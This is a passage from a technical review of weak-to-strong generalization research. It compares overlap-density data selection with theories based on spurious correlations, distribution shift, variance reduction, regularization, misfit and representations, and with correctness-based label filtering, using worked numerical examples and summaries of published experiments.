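| sentiment words | sentiment words | easy-only |

The review and its patterns are the same in every row, but whether those patterns count as easy or hard depends on the models. A weaker version of the claim is more plausible: two pairs of models will share overlap points if the same patterns are too hard for both supervisors but learnable by both students.

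The reuse experiment met that condition almost by design. The supervisor stayed the same and received only the rules' votes, while both students received the whole input. Anything the rules did not test for was therefore hard for the supervisor but potentially available to either student. The experiment suggests that overlap points can be reused with a new student, but it did not test a new supervisor.

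Part of the result could also have carried over to other student models without any real overlap, because the detector's first step sets aside the same doubtful labels for every student.

A harder test would find overlap points with one supervisor, have a second supervisor label them, and compare the resulting student with one trained on points found with the second supervisor. The result would matter to a team that wanted to use a smaller model for the search, because running a very large student over millions of candidate examples to collect its activations takes a lot of compute. It would also matter to a team that replaced its supervisor with a better one and needed to know whether its overlap points had become easy-only.

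### Other tasks

The 19 language datasets are in English and include sentiment, grammar, paraphrase, reading comprehension and commonsense questions. The nine weak-supervision datasets add tabular records, such as census data, and a few other formats. In every dataset, the student chooses from a short list of labels. Even in Anthropic HH, which contains chatbot conversations, the models classify text rather than write it.

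None of the experiments involved long answers, multi-step reasoning or agents that carry out a task over many actions. None used a model close to the current frontier, and the strongest student, Llama 3 8B, dates from 2024. In their ICLR slides, Shin and colleagues list generative tasks, such as reasoning, among the next steps. A search for 2026 papers that measure overlap on such tasks found none.

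The detector assumes that each example has one label and one confidence, so extending the method to written solutions would take more than a new dataset. Suppose a weak model writes a 200-word solution and gives each word a probability of 99%. The probability of the whole solution is then $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. A threshold on that probability would mostly separate short answers from long ones. A single solution could also be partly an overlap point and partly a hard-only one, if the weak model handles the third step using an easy pattern but guesses at the ninth.

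*DC-W2S* avoids this difficulty by labeling each step of a reasoning chain separately, and an overlap detector could also work on individual steps. The *DC-W2S* experiments show that selecting individual steps is feasible, but they do not measure overlap.

For agents, there is also no fixed pool of examples from which to estimate an overlap density, because an agent's early actions determine which situations it meets later.

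Weak-to-strong gains do occur when models write text. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters choose one reply from each pair of chatbot replies, then trained a model with seven billion parameters to write replies like the chosen ones. GPT-4o judged the replies. On prompts that test harmlessness, the weak model had a win rate of 59.8%, the student 61.5% and the strong ceiling 67.0%, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nobody has tested whether overlap explains this gain.

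### Easy patterns that are shortcuts

The overlap account relies on the easy pattern giving the right answer nearly every time, but some easy patterns do so only in a particular dataset. If most photographs of ducks show water and most photographs of sparrows show land, a model can label most of them correctly from the background. This is a *spurious correlation*, because the background goes with the label in these photographs but does not determine it. A model that relies on the background will mislabel a duck on a lawn.

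Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 bird photographs entirely by background, and the student could also learn to recognize the bird. Every photograph contains both patterns, so the overlap density is 100%.

| Photographs where background and bird disagree | Weak labels that match the bird | Weak labels that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 50 |
| 25% | 750 | 250 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |

The labels contain plenty of information about birds in the top row and none in the bottom row. The supervisor's error rate on points with an easy pattern, $\varepsilon_1$, has risen from 5% to 50%, which breaks the assumption that it is low. Overlap density does not reflect this change because it measures whether both patterns are present, not whether they indicate the same answer.

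*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies this kind of change in theory and on images. The minority group is the set of examples that go against the spurious correlation. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority group's share of the labeled data used to train the supervisor, $\eta_u$ its share of the weakly labeled data used to train the student, and $\eta_t$ its share of the test data.

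Their theory concerns linear models that predict a number. The gain takes a simple form when weak labels are unlimited and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways. Up to a positive factor, the student's advantage over its supervisor in expected squared error is

$$(p_T - 1) + m\left[(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 - (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\right]$$

Here $p_T$ grows with the number of dimensions the supervisor uses to represent the groups, and more dimensions make its estimates noisier. The quantity $m$ measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. The results below use $p_T = 2$, $m = 20$, $\eta_\ell = 0.4$ and a balanced test set ($\eta_t = 0.5$).

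| Minority share in the student's data, $\eta_u$ | Student's advantage |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.6 |

The student's advantage is largest when its data have the same mix as the supervisor's. In the last row, the student does worse than its supervisor. More weak labels would not help, since the formula already assumes an unlimited supply. The student in this case learns an average of the supervisor's labels over its own data. The supervisor's errors largely cancel in that average when the student's data have the mix the supervisor was trained on, and they cancel less as the two mixes differ more.

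Liu and colleagues' theory describes a different source of gain from the one Shin and colleagues propose. The supervisor and the student both have the features they need to predict the answer, so there is no pattern that the supervisor cannot learn. The student does better because it uses its data less noisily. The result is not about overlap, but it is relevant to the overlap account because it shows how much a gain can depend on the match between two datasets.

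### Four image benchmarks

Liu and colleagues formed ten supervisor-student pairs from five pretrained image models. They froze the models and trained only a final classifier on each. The supervisor learned from either balanced data or data with the benchmark's original bias. The researchers then varied the minority share in the student's data while holding its size fixed, and measured the student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor on a balanced test set.

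| Benchmark | What goes together in the biased data | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: pairs whose gain rose with a larger minority share | Biased supervisor: pairs whose gain fell with a larger minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird type and background | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | age and gender | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | cat or dog and indoor or outdoor scene | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
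| ImageNet-9 | object and background | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that balancing the dataset usually made the gain smaller when the supervisor was biased, even though balancing is a standard way to discourage shortcuts. Judging from the 1,000 photographs, this may be because a supervisor that relies on the background mislabels the minority photographs, so adding more of them adds labels that don't match the bird.

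A balanced supervisor's labels mostly follow the bird, but if 95% of the student's photographs have a matching background, the background predicts those labels almost as well as the bird does. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, so the student may come to rely on the background even though its supervisor never did.

These explanations in terms of easy and hard patterns go beyond what the experiments tested. Liu and colleagues cite overlap density as one of several theories of weak-to-strong generalization, but they did not run an overlap detector or estimate a density. The ten pairs combine the same five models, so seven successes out of ten are weaker evidence than seven independent successes would be. The overall direction of the results is still consistent across four benchmarks and both kinds of supervisor.

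The results suggest that if the source with the highest estimated overlap density has a very different mix of groups from the supervisor's training data, many of its apparent overlap points may have confident but wrong labels. The bandit algorithm does not account for this when choosing data sources.

### Retraining on the student's confident examples

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy, which doesn't require anyone to label the groups. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, it keeps the share of the training examples on which the student is most confident and trains the student again on those. The second round uses the generalized cross-entropy loss,

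$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gives to the weak label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the usual loss, $-\log p$. If the student gives a weak label a probability of only 1%, the usual loss is 4.6, but with $q = 0.7$ it is 1.4. A wrong label that the student confidently rejects therefore does less to pull it off course.

The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, benchmark and direction of bias. The mean improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. Selecting the confident examples mattered more consistently than the new loss. Retraining on all the examples instead lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while going back to the usual loss lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5.

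When the supervisor was biased and the student's data were balanced, the examples the student was most confident about came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct weak labels. The method therefore discarded minority-group photographs such as the duck on the lawn. Even so, on Waterbirds it raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 32% in relative terms, presumably because so many of the discarded labels were wrong.

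Liu and colleagues suggest that selecting by confidence keeps examples in which all the relevant features are clearly expressed. These sound much like overlap points whose patterns agree. But the selected examples also had more accurate labels, so the experiment has the same ambiguity as the overlap test on language models. The researchers also tuned the share of examples to keep and the value of $q$ on validation data from the balanced set, which a team with only biased data would not have.

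### Unfamiliar data

A supervisor may also have to label data unlike anything in its training set. Jeon and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise a much better one on ImageNet photographs, and then on photographs altered in 19 ways, such as by blur, fog or noise. On 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

Most of those losses were tiny, so it is fairer to say that the gain disappeared than that the student collapsed. When the experiment used AlexNet without further training, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.74 on unaltered photographs, 0.40 after a change in brightness and −0.01 with Gaussian noise. AlexNet was 5% accurate on the noisy photographs, so the student had very little to learn from.

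Less artificial changes in the data also lowered the PGR, which averaged about 0.02 across wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue scans from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. The PGR was higher on text. When a small Llama model supervised a larger one on product reviews, it was 0.11 for unfamiliar reviewers and 0.31 for familiar ones.

Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors. The student first trains on examples where they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor while it trains on the whole dataset. With three supervisors, RAVEN raised the average PGR on the three image collections to 0.16. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it had no true labels to show which one that was.

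These experiments did not measure overlap either, but they suggest how it could vanish. If noise wipes out the only features AlexNet can use but leaves some that the student can still use, an overlap point becomes a hard-only point. The noise would then take the same photographs from a high overlap density to a low one. Running the detector on both versions could test this, provided that AlexNet's confidence falls with its accuracy. If AlexNet stays confident on photographs it can no longer classify, the detector will mislabel many of the new hard-only points as overlap points.

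## Gains and selection methods that do not depend on overlap

Several theories explain how a student can outperform its supervisor even when the data contain no pattern that only the student can use. These theories are compatible with the claim that overlap points help, but they mean that a gain is not by itself evidence that a dataset contains overlap points. The most obvious alternative to selecting data by overlap is to keep the examples whose weak labels are probably correct, whatever patterns they contain.

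### A student that filters out its supervisor's noise

Students often outperform their supervisors even on tasks that both models can learn well. To explain this, *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes supervisors trained on a limited number of noisy labels. Part of such a supervisor's error, called variance, depends on which labels it happened to receive. The systematic part, called bias, would remain even with unlimited data.

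Their example is recognizing the brand of a car in a photograph. Suppose the supervisor relies on the car's design and the student on its logo, and either is enough to identify the brand. Noise in the supervisor's training labels makes it misjudge some designs. Those mistakes are almost unrelated to the logos, so for the student they behave like random label noise, which averages out as the number of weak labels grows.

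In the mathematical version, both models are linear functions of features from pre-training. The supervisor's features span $d_w$ dimensions and the student's span $d_s$. Let $r$ be, roughly, the fraction of the supervisor's dimensions that the student shares. The supervisor learns from $n$ labels with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the student from $N$ weak labels. If the features are Gaussian, the supervisor's variance is

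$$\text{Var}_{\text{weak}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\,d_w$$

The ratio of the student's variance to the supervisor's is

$$\frac{\text{Var}_{\text{student}}}{\text{Var}_{\text{weak}}} = r + (1-r)\,\frac{d_s}{N}$$

The student inherits all of the supervisor's variance in the shared dimensions, however many weak labels it gets. In the supervisor's other dimensions, the variance is multiplied by $d_s/N$. In Dong and colleagues' simulations, $d_w$ was 200 and $d_s$ was 100. With 10,000 weak labels, the student's variance by the formula is 6% of the supervisor's if the models share 10 dimensions, and 46% if they share 90.

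Tests on real data gave similar results. When five image models supervised a sixth at estimating people's ages from photographs, the performance gap recovered (PGR) tended to be higher for supervisors that shared a smaller fraction of their dimensions with the student. Those supervisors also had more dimensions overall, which could have raised the PGR, but the trend appeared again on colored digits, where the supervisors had similar numbers of dimensions. On sentences from film reviews, randomly flipping more of the training labels, up to 30%, led to a higher PGR.

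This source of gain reduces errors on examples the supervisor can handle, which $\varepsilon_1$ counts, whereas the overlap account places the gain mainly on hard-only points. A student could benefit from both. Dong and colleagues limit their claim to cases where variance dominates. When they reduced the label noise until bias mattered about as much as variance, the student sometimes failed to outperform its supervisor.

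Training the supervisor on more correctly labeled data would help tell the two sources apart. As $n$ grows, both variances shrink toward zero and this gain disappears. A supervisor that cannot use irony would still guess on hard-only reviews, so a gain from overlap points could remain.

### A student with better regularization

Besides the pre-trained student that already had the hard direction, Moniri and Hassani studied a simpler case where both models are ridge regressions. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty, $\lambda$, on large weights, which keeps the model from fitting noise too closely. The two models receive the same kind of input and can represent the same functions, so both can use the same patterns.

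The best penalty for the supervisor is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $n$ is the number of examples the supervisor learns from, and the true weights have a total squared size of 1. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above $\lambda^*$, the student never outperforms it. If the penalty is lower, the student can do better by choosing its own penalty well. (When the student has fewer weak labels than input dimensions, there may be no penalty that works.)

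The reason is easiest to see with unlimited weak labels. In that case, a student with penalty $\lambda_s$ ends up with the supervisor's weights divided by $1+\lambda_s$. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the supervisor has four examples per dimension, and it uses no penalty. Its expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is about 1/3. A student with $\lambda_s = 1/3$ shrinks every weight by a quarter, which gives an error of

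$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac34\right)^2 \times \tfrac13 = 0.25$$

The first term is the signal lost by shrinking the weights, and the second is the noise that remains. The student has therefore improved on its supervisor without learning anything new about the task. With the best penalty, 0.25 in this example, the supervisor would have had an error of about 0.24, slightly lower than the student's.

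In a second version, the student applies a lighter penalty along one direction that it learned in pre-training. Let $\zeta$ be the correlation between that direction and the correct one. The difference between the student's error and the supervisor's is then

$$\Delta - \zeta^2 \Delta_\Gamma$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference under ordinary ridge regression and $\Delta_\Gamma$ is never negative. If $\zeta$ is high enough, the student can outperform even a supervisor with the best possible penalty. This resembles the explanation of Burns and colleagues, that a pretrained model already represents the task well and needs only a hint about what to do.

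Neither result conflicts with the overlap account, but the first suggests that a student could gain on data with no overlap points if its supervisor was poorly regularized. Anyone testing the account could rule this out by tuning the supervisor properly before measuring the gain.

### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, related the gain to how much the trained student disagrees with its supervisor. They call this disagreement the *misfit*. Write $E(f,g)$ for the average squared difference between the predictions of $f$ and $g$. Their main theorem states that

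$$E(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le E(\text{weak}, \text{truth}) - E(\text{student}, \text{weak})$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The theorem applies to tasks where the answer is a number, and it makes three assumptions about the student. First, the functions the student can learn form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds for a linear layer on top of a frozen network. Second, the set contains the true function. Third, the student finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's.

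The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. It treats the supervisor, the student and the truth as three points, with $E$ as the squared distance between any two of them. The student is the point in its set nearest to the supervisor. The angle at the student, between the lines to the supervisor and to the truth, must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving toward the truth. The squared distance from supervisor to truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances. If the student can learn any linear function of its features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

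The expansion bound for overlap points treats extra disagreements between the student and its supervisor as possible new mistakes. In the setting that Charikar and colleagues study, by contrast, any move the student makes away from its supervisor brings it closer to the truth. They acknowledge that the kind of disagreement may matter in classification.

Their theorem also covers a case where overlap cannot help. If a linear student can use all of its supervisor's features as well as some of its own, it can learn the supervisor's function, and with unlimited weak labels it learns exactly that function. The misfit and the gain are then both zero, even if every example is an overlap point. This fits the SciQ experiment, in which Burns and colleagues' linear students could copy their supervisors and gained little. Overlap points can help only if something prevents perfect copying, such as limited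 data, regularization or early stopping. Shin and colleagues' student on artificial data could also have copied its supervisor, so its gain presumably depended on the small training set.

Charikar and colleagues tested the relationship on artificial data, predicting properties of molecules, and scoring essays and reviews. The gain was usually close to the misfit. But a large misfit doesn't guarantee a gain. When they made the better model the supervisor, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. The same thing happened when they pre-trained both models on very little data, because the larger network then learned worse features than its smaller supervisor.

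They also proposed choosing among several supervisors by subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error and picking the one with the lowest result. On two of three molecular datasets, this rule picked the supervisor with the best student out of eight. On the third, it picked one whose student had an error of 5.0, when the best available was 3.8. The rule needs some true labels to measure each supervisor's error. Some of the differences were negative, which an error cannot be, so the approximations in the theory were far from exact.

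In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to classification with cross-entropy loss. When the student's functions don't form a convex set, they consider weighted averages of $k$ strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as $k$ grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for a loss that compares the two models' output distributions. It also warns that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels.

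Experimenters measure misfit after training the student, so it cannot replace overlap density as a guide to collecting data. The two ideas could both apply to the same experiment. Overlap points would explain why a student corrects certain labels, and misfit would measure how much it departed from them.

### Predicting the result from the models' representations

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for a prediction that requires neither true labels nor a trained student. Their theory starts from the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the strong ceiling model, which they call the prediction gap. If both models learn linear functions of fixed features, then

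$$\text{prediction gap} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\big\|P_s(I-P_w)\,y\big\|^2$$

where $y$ lists the true labels of the student's $n$ training examples. The matrix $P_w$ keeps the part of $y$ that the weak model can express with its main features, so $(I-P_w)\,y$ is what it gets wrong. The matrix $P_s$ then keeps the part of those errors that the strong model can express with its own main features. The student learns these errors and avoids the rest.

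In one of their examples, the student's main feature is the correct answer $y$, which has a variance of 1. The supervisor has access only to a noisy version, $\sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,z$, where $z$ is unrelated noise. Its best prediction is about $0.6y + 0.49z$, with an average squared error of 0.40. The noise accounts for 0.24 of this, and predicting only 60% of the right value accounts for the other 0.16. The student has no main feature that matches $z$, so it predicts $0.6y$. This removes the noise but keeps the underestimate, so the student's error is 0.16. As in Charikar and colleagues' theory, the gain of 0.24 equals the misfit on new examples.

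The student in this example can also fit every weak label in its training set, including the noise, by using many minor features that don't matter on new data. Xue and colleagues criticize the expansion theory used by Shin and colleagues because it leaves out such cases, attributing every correction to the student's failure to fit wrong labels. The criticism applies more to the theorem than to the idea of overlap, because Oh and colleagues proved that a student can memorize its wrong labels and still learn the hard pattern from overlap points.

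Leaving $y$ out of the formula gives a measure that needs no labels, $\|P_s(I-P_w)\|$. It is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any list of labels, and a lower value predicts a better student. Xue and colleagues tested it in three experiments, each with one student and many supervisors. In the first, 150 small transformers supervised a larger model on molecular properties. In the second, 22 text-embedding models supervised another on moral judgments. In the third, 28 language models supervised the full fine-tuning of Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension.

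| | Xue and colleagues' measure | Overlap density |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | supervisors, for one student and one dataset | datasets or sources, for one pair of models |
| What it needs | both models' features for the same unlabeled examples | the weak model's confidence in its labels, and features or raw inputs in which hard patterns are visible |
| Must the weak model be trained on the task first? | no | yes |
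| What the experimenter sets | a cutoff for the main features and a regularization strength | a method for finding two thresholds |
| Main tests | 8 datasets and 200 supervisors | 28 datasets, mostly with one pair of language models |
| Reported result | high rank correlations with the student's error | graphs in which accuracy generally rises with overlap |

Xue and colleagues' measure is better supported as a predictor, because they report a correlation for each dataset and tested many more models. It also predicted results among the smaller language models in the third experiment, where the supervisor's size did not. But they correlated the measure with the student's error, not with the student's gain over the supervisor. A better supervisor should lower both the measure and the student's error, so some of the correlation may reflect how good each supervisor was.

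The measure also cannot do the job Shin and colleagues designed overlap density for. Every comparison held the dataset fixed, so the experiments don't show whether the measure could choose between a newspaper archive and a forum as sources of film reviews. The formula also leaves out the labels, so it would give the same value for two tasks on the same reviews, such as judging their sentiment and identifying the film's genre.

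### Selecting labels that are likely to be correct

A different way to choose data is to estimate which weak labels are right. Three recent methods do this with different signals.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained the strong model to estimate the probability that it can already answer a question, using science questions with true labels from another dataset, ARC. If the estimate is above 0.8, the strong model's own answer replaces the weak label. Otherwise the weak label stays, with a small adjustment toward the labels of similar examples. The method changes labels instead of discarding examples. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen-14B with a supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters.

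| Dataset | Weak model | Student, ordinary training | Student, selective method | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The PGR rose from 0.45 to 0.71 on SciQ, from 0.18 to 0.41 on BoolQ and from 0.21 to 0.45 on CosmosQA. The improvement over other methods was less consistent. On BoolQ, the best of five alternative loss functions scored 83.3%, practically the same as this method. The signal also carried over poorly to unfamiliar subjects. After training on ARC, the strong model ranked a question it could answer above one it could not 89% of the time on SciQ, but only 48% of the time on math word problems, which is no better than chance.

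*Trust Functions* filters the supervisor's labels using a signal from its activations. Across several domains, students trained on the labels that passed the filter often matched students trained on true labels and sometimes exceeded them. The researchers also built a chain in which each student became the next supervisor, and performance improved at each step. The gains came partly from having fewer wrong labels, but the filter also favored easier examples and produced training signals that were more consistent with each other.

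*DC-W2S* uses agreement as its selection signal. Its biology questions include whether suppressing one gene in a line of liver cells affects the activity of another. Datasets for such questions usually contain only the final answer, so the labels for individual steps have to come from weak sources, such as language models acting as judges and repeated attempts to finish the reasoning from a given step. The method aims for a balanced mixture of reliable and less reliable steps, so it does not select purely for correctness.

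### Where the two rules disagree

The weak model correctly labels the review "Dreadful from start to finish" as negative. A rule that selects correct labels keeps this review, but one that selects overlap points drops it because it contains no irony for the student to learn.

The thousand reviews from earlier show how much this matters. They consist of 400 easy-only, 300 overlap and 300 hard-only reviews. The weak labels are wrong on 5% of the easy-only and overlap reviews and on half of the hard-only reviews. The last two columns count the labels that match the irony's meaning and those that contradict it.

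| Selection rule | Reviews kept | Weak labels correct | Match the irony | Contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 81.5% | 435 | 165 |
| Keep every correct label | 815 | 100% | 435 | 0 |
| Drop all hard-only reviews | 700 | 95% | 285 | 15 |
| Drop all hard-only reviews, then keep 300 at random | 300 | 95% | about 122 | about 6 |
| Keep only overlap reviews | 300 | 95% | 285 | 15 |

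A perfect correctness rule does better than a perfect overlap rule because it keeps the 150 hard-only reviews that the weak model labeled correctly by chance. The student learns as much about irony from each of these as from an overlap review. But a rule that relies on the weak model could not find them. If the weak model cannot detect irony, neither its confidence nor its internal representations can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Such a rule can at best drop all the hard-only reviews, as in the third row.

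The student then gets the same evidence about irony as it would from the overlap rule, plus 400 easy-only reviews that may push it toward relying on sentiment words. The overlap rule has a clear advantage only when the team can use a limited number of training examples. If the limit is 300, the rule supplies more than twice as many useful examples of irony.

Unlike either kind of rule, Lang, Huang and Li's method could correct the supervisor's label on a hard-only review without any overlap points. If the strong model learned to recognize irony in pre-training, and the method detects that it did, the strong model's own label can replace the supervisor's guess. The method would not help with a hard pattern that the strong model has yet to learn.

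### What a correctness filter can lose

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports that only removing wrongly labeled questions can lower the quality of the questions that remain, and a student trained on them may generalize poorly to hard questions. It proposes a two-stage method to improve both the labels and the questions. In tests on two math benchmarks with three families of language models, the method significantly improved the PGR over ordinary training, and some students reached a PGR of 1, the level of the strong ceiling.

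A lack of overlap points may be one reason this filtering hurts the student. A supervisor tends to be wrong on hard questions, so a filter that removes its mistakes also removes many of the examples that contain hard patterns. If few of the remaining examples are overlap points, the student has little to learn those patterns from. However, the study did not measure overlap, and a shortage of hard questions could hurt the student for other reasons.

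*Trust Functions* shows that favoring easier examples does not always hurt the student. Its filter favored them, but its students often did as well as students trained on true labels. This may be because the easier examples included plenty of overlap points, or because the students had already learned the hard patterns in pre-training.

### A comparison nobody has run

No published study appears to have compared overlap selection with any of these methods on the same tasks. Lang, Huang and Li compared their method with ordinary training and five other loss functions, but not with another data selection method.

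Their results and Shin and colleagues' share two datasets, SciQ and BoolQ, but the scores are not comparable. On SciQ, for example, students trained only on detected overlap points scored about 70% to 72.5%, against 90.6% for the selective method. The overlap students were linear classifiers on top of Llama 3 8B, trained with a supervisor of half a billion parameters, while the selective method fully fine-tuned a larger student, with a larger supervisor and extra true labels from ARC.

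A fair comparison would use the same pair of models and the same number of training examples for every selection rule. It should also account for the overlap detector's first step, which is already a crude correctness filter. Experimenters could replace that step with the filter from *Trust Functions*, then train one student on the remaining examples with the highest overlap scores and another on a random selection of the same size. If the first student did better on hard examples, searching for overlap would provide a benefit beyond that of a good correctness filter.
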